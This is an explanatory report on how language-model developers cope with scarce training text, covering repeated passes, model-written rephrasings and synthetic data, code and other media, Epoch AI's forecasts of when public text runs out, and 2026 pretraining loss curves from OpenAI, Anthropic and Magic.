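Developers often check for overfitting by comparing a model's loss on held-out text with its loss on text it has already read, and treat a large gap as a sign of memorising. This check would not have revealed the damage from consecutive replay, because the gap almost disappeared even as the model became much worse. A plausible reason is that the model memorised each shard and then forgot it as later shards overwrote it.

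### Compute costs and the scale of the tests

The next table compares how much compute several methods need with how much they reduce the loss. The last column divides the reduction in loss by the number of times the compute doubles.

| Method | Unique tokens | Unique tokens per parameter | Training compute | Drop in loss (nats) | Drop per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the usual weight decay (Lovelace and colleagues) | 250M | 0.25 | same | 0.13 | free |
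| Ensemble of eight models (Kim and colleagues) | 200M | 0.7 per member | 8× | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| The same ensemble distilled into one model | 200M | 0.7 | over 8× | 0.21 | under 0.07 |
| Three combined alterations (Chen and colleagues) | 75M | 0.5 | 4.3× | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Extra training on masked copies (Xu and colleagues) | 100M | 0.07 | about 2× | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The rows use different baselines. Chen's had weak decay, which left easy gains, while Xu's had carefully tuned decay. More text would still help more than any of the methods that need extra compute. Doubling a 200-million-token corpus lowers the loss by about 0.27 nats, according to the data-scaling curve that Kim's group fitted to the standard recipe. That is more than three times the gain from doubling the compute through an ensemble.

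Diffusion takes the most compute of these methods. Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs at least about a hundred times the training compute of an ordinary model to reach its best performance. Generating text can also take 16 to 4,700 times as much compute, depending on the length. Training even an ensemble of eight models at Llama 3.1 405B's scale would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

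None of these studies repeats a corpus of 100 billion or more unique tokens. The longest run, by Ni's team, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of code, of which only 10 billion were unique. The team also trained on 96 billion unique tokens, but for a single pass, and the ordinary model beat the diffusion model. Chai and Xiong repeated 25 billion tokens twice, without any of these methods. The largest direct test of these methods is the weight-decay experiment by Fang's group, which used about 25 billion unique tokens.

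The models in the table also had less than one unique token per parameter, whereas a trillion-token corpus would provide 2.5 for a 405B model and 125 for an 8B model. The fivefold gain that Kim's group estimated therefore probably shrinks in large runs, where there is less overfitting to prevent. For an 8B model with a trillion tokens, most of these methods would add computation for little benefit. They are best suited to a dense model of several hundred billion parameters on a strictly filtered corpus, or to a language or subject with only about 100 million usable tokens, roughly the amount used in the table's experiments.

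## Writing new training text from old: rephrased and synthetic tokens

Rephrasing changes a passage much more than random tokenization or hiding tokens, which alter it a little on each pass. A language model rewrites the document in other words or another format, and the developer trains on both versions. The synthetic part of Nemotron-CC consists of such rewrites.

In rephrasing, the facts are supposed to come from the source document, whereas in an older kind of synthetic text, a large model writes textbooks or stories from a list of topics and supplies the facts itself. A rephrasing model has to write well but doesn't need much factual knowledge, so developers can use a small one, which makes trillions of tokens affordable.

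### From web page to rewrite

Su and colleagues first cut each document into segments made of whole lines, because the rewriting model dropped more detail as its input got longer. The maximum length, including the prompt, ranged from 512 to 2,000 tokens depending on the kind of rewrite.

They gave each segment to Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, along with one of five instructions. The model had to paraphrase the text in the style of Wikipedia, condense it into a shorter passage, restate only the useful knowledge in it, list its key facts, or write up to eight questions and answers about it.

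Software then removed unfinished outputs, outputs shorter than 50 tokens, formatting marks and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". It rejoined Wikipedia-style passages from the same document. It shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and added some to the end of the original segment.

Low-quality pages got only the Wikipedia-style paraphrase, which was meant to remove noise and errors. High-quality pages got all five treatments, to produce more tokens from good sources. The team did not rewrite the medium-quality pages because it lacked the time and computing power.

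| Source | Kind of rewrite | Source tokens | Synthetic tokens | Tokens per source token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Wikipedia style | 403.0B | 336.3B | 0.83 |
| High quality | Wikipedia style | 451.3B | 372.9B | 0.83 |
| High quality | Questions and answers | 451.3B | 499.5B | 1.11 |
| High quality | Condensed passage | 451.3B | 157.6B | 0.35 |
| High quality | Restated knowledge | 451.3B | 303.6B | 0.67 |
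| High quality | List of facts | 451.3B | 203.2B | 0.45 |

The high-quality pages yielded about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 3.4 for every original token. The question-and-answer row has more tokens than its source, which suggests that the count includes the original segments. If so, much of that text repeats the source word for word, with some questions at the end.

The whole job took roughly 10²³ operations, assuming two operations per parameter for each token read or written. That is about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens, and about 0.3% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

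### Rewrites against repeats

Su and colleagues tested whether rewrites work better than repeats by training 8B models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model trained on its high-quality web pages eight times. For another, they replaced four of the eight passes with rewritten versions. They also trained two models on a mix that included low-quality pages, leaving those pages unchanged for one model and rewriting them for the other.

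| Training mix | MMLU | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality pages, eight passes | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| High-quality pages, four passes plus rewrites | 53.6 | 56.7 |
| Low-quality pages as found | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| Low-quality pages rewritten | 47.1 | 54.0 |

Replacing half of the repeats raised the average score by 0.9 points, with gains on eight of the ten benchmarks. MMLU rose by only 0.2 points, well within the 1.1-point variation that Mizrahi and colleagues measured between identical runs. The 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues also predicts a small gain, even from perfect substitutes. In that formula, the fifth to eighth passes over a text are still worth about 70% as much as fresh text.

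Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average by 1.5 points but lowered MMLU by 1.1. The team suspects that the rewriting model introduced false statements. Noise could also explain a drop of that size.

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a larger gain, though DatologyAI sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. The company trained 1B-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. Half of each run was high-quality web text, and the other half varied.

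| Second half of the run | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same 10 billion tokens again | 45.5 |
| 10 billion fresh tokens | 46.2 |
| Model-written continuations of web text | 46.2 |
| Simple summaries of the first half | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia, textbook-style text written by a larger model | 47.1 |
| BeyondWeb's mixture of rewrites | 50.4 |

Fresh text beat repeated text by only 0.7 points, while the rewrites beat fresh text by 4.2. That 4.2-point gain can't come from making up for missing text, because the fresh-text run had no shortage. Some of it probably comes from packing more information into each token, and some from formats that resemble the benchmarks, such as questions and answers. The rewriting model may also have added knowledge, since it was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for the continuations. The experiment is good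 evidence that rewriting improves scores, but weak evidence about what to do when unique text runs out.

Rewrites have a clearer advantage over repeats when text is very scarce. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on about two unique tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for a 405B model with a trillion unique tokens. The 2B model stopped improving after about 13 passes over its 4 billion tokens, when it scored as well as a model trained on 21.8 billion fresh tokens. With rewrites added, it scored as well as one trained on 73.9 billion, 3.4 times as many.

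The rewriter was an existing 1B-parameter model that the team trained further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text that was well written, faithful to the source, and not yet learned by the model in pretraining. Whenever pretraining stalled, the team updated the rewriter and generated a new batch. At the 400M size, the rewrites closed 39% of the gap between repeated and fresh text without this extra training and 79% with it. But the comparison uses benchmark scores, so part of the 3.4-fold gain may come from the format.

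### Rewriters trained only on the same corpus

A developer can train the rewriter on the scarce corpus itself to rule out knowledge from outside it. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first used a small existing model to find pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They then trained a model that had been pretrained on the corpus to write one document of a pair when given the other. Finally, they ran this model over the whole corpus to produce new documents that share a topic with their sources but do not paraphrase them.

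They compared this with repeating the corpus 20 times and with training on much more real text. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks and, in the last column, perplexity results on a separate web collection.

| Model and token budget | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Share of accuracy gain recovered | Share of perplexity gain recovered |
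|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 200B tokens | 10B | 75B | 47.7 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 42% | 52% |
| 3B, 1T tokens | 50B | 125B | 55.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 49% | 17% |
| 6B, 1T tokens | 50B | 250B | 58.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 58% | 29% |

Yang and colleagues say their synthetic text recovers up to 60% of the gain from 20 times more unique data. The best figure, 58%, comes from a comparison with only about ten times more, because the team had 482 billion unique tokens for its trillion-token runs. They argue that this makes little difference, since in a smaller test 200 billion tokens used twice did about as well as 400 billion used once. A more serious limitation is that the synthetic text recovered less than a third of the perplexity gain in the longer runs. The comparison also matched only the number of training tokens and did not count the compute used to generate the documents.

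Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted the compute used to generate synthetic text. They gave models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters only 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over that text, then used 1,000 documents rewritten by a much stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. The rewriter turned the text into mathematics lessons, lists of common questions, tables and tutorials.

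At every model size, the best mixture of real and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best run on real text alone. The best share of rewrites rose with compute. For the 3B model, it was 13% with enough compute for three passes over the real text and 71% with enough for 24. The 71% mixture used fewer than five passes over the real text, plus about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or nearly twelve for every original token. So once further passes over the real text brought little benefit, using the extra compute to rewrite it lowered the loss more than repeating it did.

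Since the rewriter was trained on almost nothing except the same 5 billion tokens, most of the gain must come from presenting the same information differently. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a model learns something from text written by another model trained on the same corpus.

### Whether a rewrite is unique text

Rewrites pass the usual deduplication as unique text, but they mostly repeat the meaning of the originals. Yu and Xiong measured how close documents were in meaning to their paraphrases and found an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some developers also remove documents that are close in meaning, and such a filter would probably discard many rewrites.

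During training, however, rewrites behave more like fresh text than like repeats, at least in small models. Roberts and colleagues' scaling law counts every rewritten token as a full token and applies an overfitting penalty only to repeats of real text. When fitted to runs with up to 18 passes' worth of compute, the law predicted the loss of longer runs to within 0.74%.

Whether rewrites count as unique text or as repetition makes little difference for the full Nemotron-CC dataset but a large one for its high-quality subset. For a 405B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, under Chai and Xiong's law for the harm from repetition, counting the full dataset's rewrites as unique lowers the excess loss by about 0.003 bits per byte. For the high-quality subset, it lowers the excess from about 0.4 to 0.1 bits per byte. These are long extrapolations from small models, but they suggest that rewrites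 matter most to developers who filter strictly and train large models.

Rewriting can't supply facts missing from the source, unless the rewriter adds them from its own training. It can also distort facts in the source. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a forum post about coffee in San Diego said a café had good coffee and average baristas, but a synthetic document based on the post called the baristas "amazing".

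The same team estimated that 15.1% of the documents from its smallest setting contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents. With more text and a 6B model, the rate fell to 6.5%. A model has more freedom in writing these documents than in paraphrasing, but small models make mistakes in stricter formats too. When Yu and Xiong asked a 1B model to turn documents into questions and answers, only 34.8% of its outputs were faithful to the source, though reinforcement learning raised this to 96.1%. Su and colleagues used a much larger rewriter, which probably made fewer errors, but they did not check the accuracy of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text.

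Similar content may also lose value as models grow. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes two models with 23 billion active parameters, each trained on about 20 trillion tokens with different proportions of the same sources. Small-scale tests had favoured the mixture with more scientific text. In the full runs, that mixture led on scientific text early on, but the other overtook it about halfway through. The team suspects that two high-quality sources with many near-copies and little variety caused the reversal. They made up 11.8% of the mixture that fell behind and 0.3% of the other. Those sources were not rewrites, but large numbers of rewrites from the same pages could have a similar effect.

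### Model collapse and the share of real text

A language model tends to produce common phrases and ideas more often than rare ones. If a second model learns from its output, and a third from the second's, rare material gradually disappears. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in 2024. Su and colleagues plan to use better models to write better training data, which will train better models. They see this loop as an advantage, but it could also lead to collapse.

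Text seems to lose variety after even one round of rewriting. Yu and Xiong found that text from their untrained rewriter was more predictable than real text and lacked much of its unusual material. Their trained rewriter came closer to real text, but a gap remained. Their earlier work, *RePro* (2025), found that a simple rephrasing method could make a 3B model worse, which they attributed to limited variety.

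Mixing in real text is the usual protection. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained 1B models on up to 200 billion tokens. Training only on rewritten web text or only on question-and-answer text did not produce significantly better models than training on ordinary web text, but mixing either kind with web text helped substantially. Textbook-style synthetic text worked much better as one third of the mix than as two thirds.

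Roberts and colleagues explain this with a formula for the loss that remains in a very large model after a very long run. If s is the share of rewrites in the training text, this floor is

floor = E₀ − a × log(1 − (1 − p) × s) − b × log(q + (1 − q) × s)

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The constant p measures how well rewrites can replace real text, and q measures how well real text can replace rewrites, where 1 means perfectly. The term with p grows as rewrites replace real text, while the term with q shrinks as rewrites supply formats that the real text lacks. When neither kind can fully replace the other, the best mixture usually contains both.

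In experiments with plentiful real text, the best share of rewrites for general text was under 10% when training used 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²². For mathematics and code, it reached 100%. The real text was educational web pages, while the 1.7B model that produced the rewrites had trained on good collections of mathematics and code, so the rewrites were a way to pass on that knowledge.

The team tested the 32% estimate by training a 22B model with 10²² operations. The model had a lower loss than models trained with no rewrites, half rewrites or only rewrites. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. A model trained partly on rewritten text can therefore outperform the model that rewrote it.

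The average loss was 0.983 bits per byte with rewrites and 1.061 without. A third of that gain came from a single test set of programming languages, and most of the rest came from social media and other informal text. On two ordinary web collections, the loss changed by less than 0.01. Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrases would stop helping models larger than about 7 billion parameters. The average result at 22B contradicts that projection, but it may still hold for ordinary web text, where the gain was small.

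These studies rely on a supply of real text, but models now write some of the pages on the web. Roberts and colleagues reduced this problem by using only pages from before 2023. A developer who needs recent pages has to detect and remove machine-written text instead.

### How developers differ

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest known uses of synthetic text. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of these went into the mix, about 40% of the training run, or roughly 7 trillion tokens, was synthetic.

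DatologyAI argues that rewriting can make training text more useful as well as more plentiful. Its researchers estimate that less than 3% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use language models through conversation. Rewriting can supply the missing formats and increase the information per token. DatologyAI found that a single style of rewriting gave diminishing returns in longer runs, while a variety of styles kept helping. It also found little benefit from using rewriting models larger than 3 billion parameters.

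NVIDIA rephrases web pages mainly to increase the supply of good text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it extended rephrasing to the next-best group of pages, applying five prompts to pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots to produce 2.1 trillion new tokens. Rewriting reduced the repetition in Droste and colleagues' training run but did not end it, because they trained on Nemotron-CC's synthetic text for several epochs.

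Microsoft AI made the opposite choice for MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Its main pretraining run covered 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, with no text written by language models. The team also tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It used language models to clean documents, but only to decide which parts of the original to keep.

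Microsoft AI's principle is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It argues that imitating another model helps a model gain abilities faster but makes it harder to steer and less robust in long reinforcement learning. It also wants data with a clear origin for business customers. The company has its own web crawler and buys licensed text, which makes this choice easier than it would be for a smaller developer. Other Microsoft researchers took a different approach with the earlier Phi-4 model, which DatologyAI lists among those that used rephrased text.

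Comparing the finished models can't settle the disagreement, because they differ in size, data and later training. The controlled experiments support including some rewrites, but they measure loss and benchmark scores after pretraining, and Microsoft AI's concern is how well a model learns afterwards.

### Code, other languages and other media

Developers can also train on text other than ordinary English web pages, such as code. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, replacing part of the natural-language text with Python. Scores on natural-language tasks held up until code made up about half of the mix, then fell quickly. A developer short of natural-language text could therefore use code for a large part of a run with little loss of language ability.

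Good code is limited too, and the Olmo 3 team trained on its supply three times. A larger share of code also leaves less room for other subjects. Microsoft AI trained 183 small models on 61 mixtures and found that, among the best mixtures, a lower loss on code meant a higher loss on web pages.

Other languages offer more raw text, since most of Common Crawl is not in English. A model can train on this text directly, as Trinity Large did with 14 languages, or developers can translate it. The Nemotron 3 Nano team translated pages from nine languages into English but found after training began that its quality classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, including adverts and everyday conversations. A translation adds new facts only when the original contains information missing from the English corpus.

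Scanned and formatted documents are a sizeable source of training text, and academic PDFs were the second largest source in Olmo 3's mix. How a developer converts a document affects how many tokens it yields. Microsoft AI trains on Wikipedia's raw markup, which is about three times as long as the plain text, because it gave better results.

Transcribed speech adds little text at this scale. *The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech is about 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token run. Transcripts may still be valuable for their conversational style.

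Images can add far more tokens if the model reads them directly, as the Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 models do. But these tokens ease a text shortage only to the extent that learning from images improves a model's use of language.

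## Forecasts of when public text runs out, and how pretraining stands in 2026

Rewriting, translation and other media stretch the supply of text. How much developers need them depends on how much public text exists and how fast training sets grow. In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) estimated when the largest training sets would use up all usable public text written by people. Their 2024 revision gave new estimates and a much later date.

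### The stock of public text

The revised forecast starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. The team estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for the uncertainty in each one raises the median to 510 trillion.

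| Source | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130T | 100T to 260T |
| Indexed web | 510T | 130T to 2,100T |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines don't list | 3,100T | 1,900T to 5,200T |
| Images | 300T | none given |
| Video | 1,350T | none given |

The estimate for the whole web is based on the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, assumed that each user writes about the same amount every year, and added up the yearly totals. They treat the result as an upper bound because crawlers can't reach much of that text. The image and video figures count about 30 tokens for each image or second of video.

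The team adjusted the raw stock for quality and repetition to estimate the effective stock. It judged that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. It also concluded from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that extra epochs can multiply the value of a corpus by 3 to 15, but lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes. Assuming a fifth of the indexed web is usable and repetition makes each token worth about four, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. In a summary of the revision under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

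### From stock to date

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend line to the training set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would grow from 10 to 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, reaching that size in 2028. The team combined this trend with a projection of training compute and got a median year of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

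The next table shows how far the date moves when one assumption goes from the low to the high end of its range and the others stay fixed. The shifts assume growth of 2.4-fold a year, except in the row that varies the growth rate.

| Assumption | Range | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the indexed web | 130T to 2,100T tokens | 3.2 years |
| Tokens per parameter, compared with the Chinchilla ratio | 1 to 100 times | 2.6 years |
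| Growth of training sets | 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold a year | 2.4 years |
| Share of web text good enough to use | 10% to 40% | 1.6 years |
| Value of repetition | 3 to 5 times | 0.6 years |
| Growth of the web | 0% to 10% a year | 0.5 years |

Demand for training text grows exponentially, so even large errors in the estimated stock move the forecast date by only a few years. Doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by less than ten months.

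The second row reflects the overtraining of small models. At fixed compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters a hundredfold takes ten times as many tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring the exhaustion of public text forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 would bring it forward to 2025.

The stock already includes the gain from repeating text, so developers would have to start repeating before that date. Without that gain, the usable indexed web is about 100 trillion tokens, which the same trend reaches in 2027.

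Epoch AI's estimate of the usable share may also be too high. Nemotron-CC holds 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real English text, which is 3.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Common Crawl and well below its lower limit of 10%. Part of the gap is text in other languages. If the rest of the indexed web yielded English text at the same rate, the whole indexed web would hold about 17 trillion unique tokens of it, less than several 2026 models processed in training. This calculation is crude, and a looser filter would give more, but it shows that the forecast depends on a judgement about quality that developers disagree about.

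### The record of the forecasts

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that models would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good training data was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The forecast came true in one sense, because Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024 with a training set of over 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock.

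The earlier forecast underestimated the supply of text. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, and Villalobos and colleagues say this raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text for several epochs added another factor of two to five. Together, these corrections account for nearly all of the increase from 10 to 300 trillion.

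The revised forecast overestimated demand for 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 would give about 24 trillion in mid-2025, 58 trillion in mid-2026 and almost 90 trillion by the end of 2026. Published budgets were above that path at first, then stopped growing. Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and the largest disclosed text budgets of 2026 are still between 20 and 33 trillion.

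The leading American companies don't publish token budgets, but Anthropic has given a bound on compute. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A run of 10²⁶ operations would process 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 82 trillion at DeepSeek-V3's ratio of about 400 tokens per active parameter. Only a model with fewer than about 55 billion active parameters could train on 300 trillion tokens with that much compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 49 billion, so such a run is possible in principle, but there is no published evidence that anyone has done one.

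So developers probably haven't used up the stock of text in the 2024 forecast as of late 2026, the first year in the forecast's range. Good text could still be scarce, because a developer might stop lengthening its runs either after running short of it or after deciding to spend compute elsewhere, and the published totals would look the same in both cases.

### Falling loss at OpenAI

If a shortage of text were already stalling pretraining, base models would have stopped getting better at predicting unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, presents OpenAI's measurements of how well base models predict such text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits to AI progress until they can monitor their models better.

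OpenAI measured the log-perplexity (average loss in nats) of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. A loss of 0.99 means a model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

The table combines OpenAI's values with those Anthropic published twelve days later, as reported by 机器之心 and, for the first two models, by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

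| Base model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
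| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company chose its own test. Within each series, loss barely moved for a long time and then fell quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

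The long flat stretch is at least consistent with a shortage of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, with GPT-4.5 the main exception. OpenAI described itself as more limited by data for GPT-4.5. But the company was also putting its effort into reasoning models in those years, and the line would also be flat if it had stopped trying to improve its base models.

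The fall in loss in 2026 is harder to explain by more text or compute alone. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 405B model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens could lower its loss by at most 4%, even with unlimited text and parameters. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is loose, since the constants describe web text and OpenAI's test text is code, which is more predictable. Still, a gap this large suggests that OpenAI changed its training methods or its mixture of text.

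### Whether the measurements can be trusted

Three features of OpenAI's test could distort the curve. The held-out set is small, as the company admits. The tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this, a concern raised in Mowshowitz's post. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so their results on a code test would improve even if they were no better at predicting other text.

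Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence on Ord's point. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other sources, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements agreed closely, which supports using code as a stand-in for text in general, at least among open models. OpenAI may have shifted its training mix towards code more than the open models' developers did.

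A company can also change a model's loss without changing what the finished model can do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives changes to the tokenizer, the dataset or the training objective as ways to do this. Its extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be very capable but would have infinite loss.

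### Anthropic's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's curve in reply. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling-law study that the Chinchilla team later corrected. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

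GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores are ten points apart.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capability. A run's total compute is therefore a much weaker indicator of a model's capability than its loss. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

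Both curves therefore show that pretraining is still improving quickly, but not whether a shortage of unique text is slowing it, because neither company published the token budget, number of unique tokens or compute behind any point. A loss of 0.225 could come from more text, better text, a larger model, a better algorithm or all of these. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same plot against training compute. A plot against unique tokens would be even more useful for judging the effect of text.

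### Two studies that separate data from other causes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate how much past progress came from model recipes and how much from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text corpus, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to recent collections such as Ultra-FineWeb, whose filters predict which text will improve a model. Because a single held-out text wouldn't give a fair comparison of models trained on different corpora, they compared scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks.

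At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 corpus matched the performance of the 2019 corpus with 12.0 times less compute, and the newer recipes reduced compute 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they reduce compute about 44-fold.

The experiment's twelvefold gain must come almost entirely from the quality of the text, although the paper's title suggests that pretraining needs ever more text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 corpus was large enough to supply that many tokens in a single pass.

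Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models, which may learn more from a bigger, rougher collection. They add that model research may contribute most by keeping training stable across many chips, which makes very large runs possible. That benefit would not show up in an experiment on small models. They also did not test synthetic text. If it adds little, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because curation can improve a fixed supply of web text only so far.

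The second study, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), comes from Magic, a company that builds coding agents. It compares Magic's base models with the best open ones on text that Magic kept out of its training data. The table gives the loss in bits per byte.

| Test text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ operations) | Magic, smaller run (1.6 × 10²³) | Magic, larger run (1.6 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
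| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

Magic's smaller run matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on code and papers with about a fiftieth of its compute and roughly half of GPT-3's. The company attributes this efficiency to tens of changes to the model's design, the optimizer, the training objective and the choice of data. Its current recipe is about 500 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024.

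Magic did not publish the size or token budget of its models, but compute limits both. At six operations per active parameter per token, the smaller run could have processed DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens only if the model had about 0.8 billion active parameters. With 10 billion, it would have processed about 2.6 trillion tokens, and with Kimi K2's 32 billion, only 0.8 trillion. So unless the model was tiny, Magic reached DeepSeek's loss on roughly a tenth of the tokens or fewer. A single strictly filtered dataset could supply that many tokens with little or no repetition.

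The result has two limits. First, Magic chose its mix for coding and AI research and deliberately gave less weight to local news, sports and facts about notable people. Better algorithms can't give a model facts that its training text doesn't contain, so the volume of text still matters for broad knowledge. Second, after a short stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 65% for DeepSeek's finished model. Magic presumes that the open models had far more reinforcement learning, which would explain much of the gap. The larger run scored 72%.

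### The case that text is the limit

All of this progress is compatible with the view that text is the limit. A more efficient recipe reduces the text needed to reach a given loss, but a company competing at the frontier uses all the compute it has, whatever loss it has already reached. The best demonstrated way to use more compute is still to train a larger model for longer. Magic itself used its savings to train with ten times the compute. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁸ operations needs about 180 trillion tokens, however efficient the recipe is.

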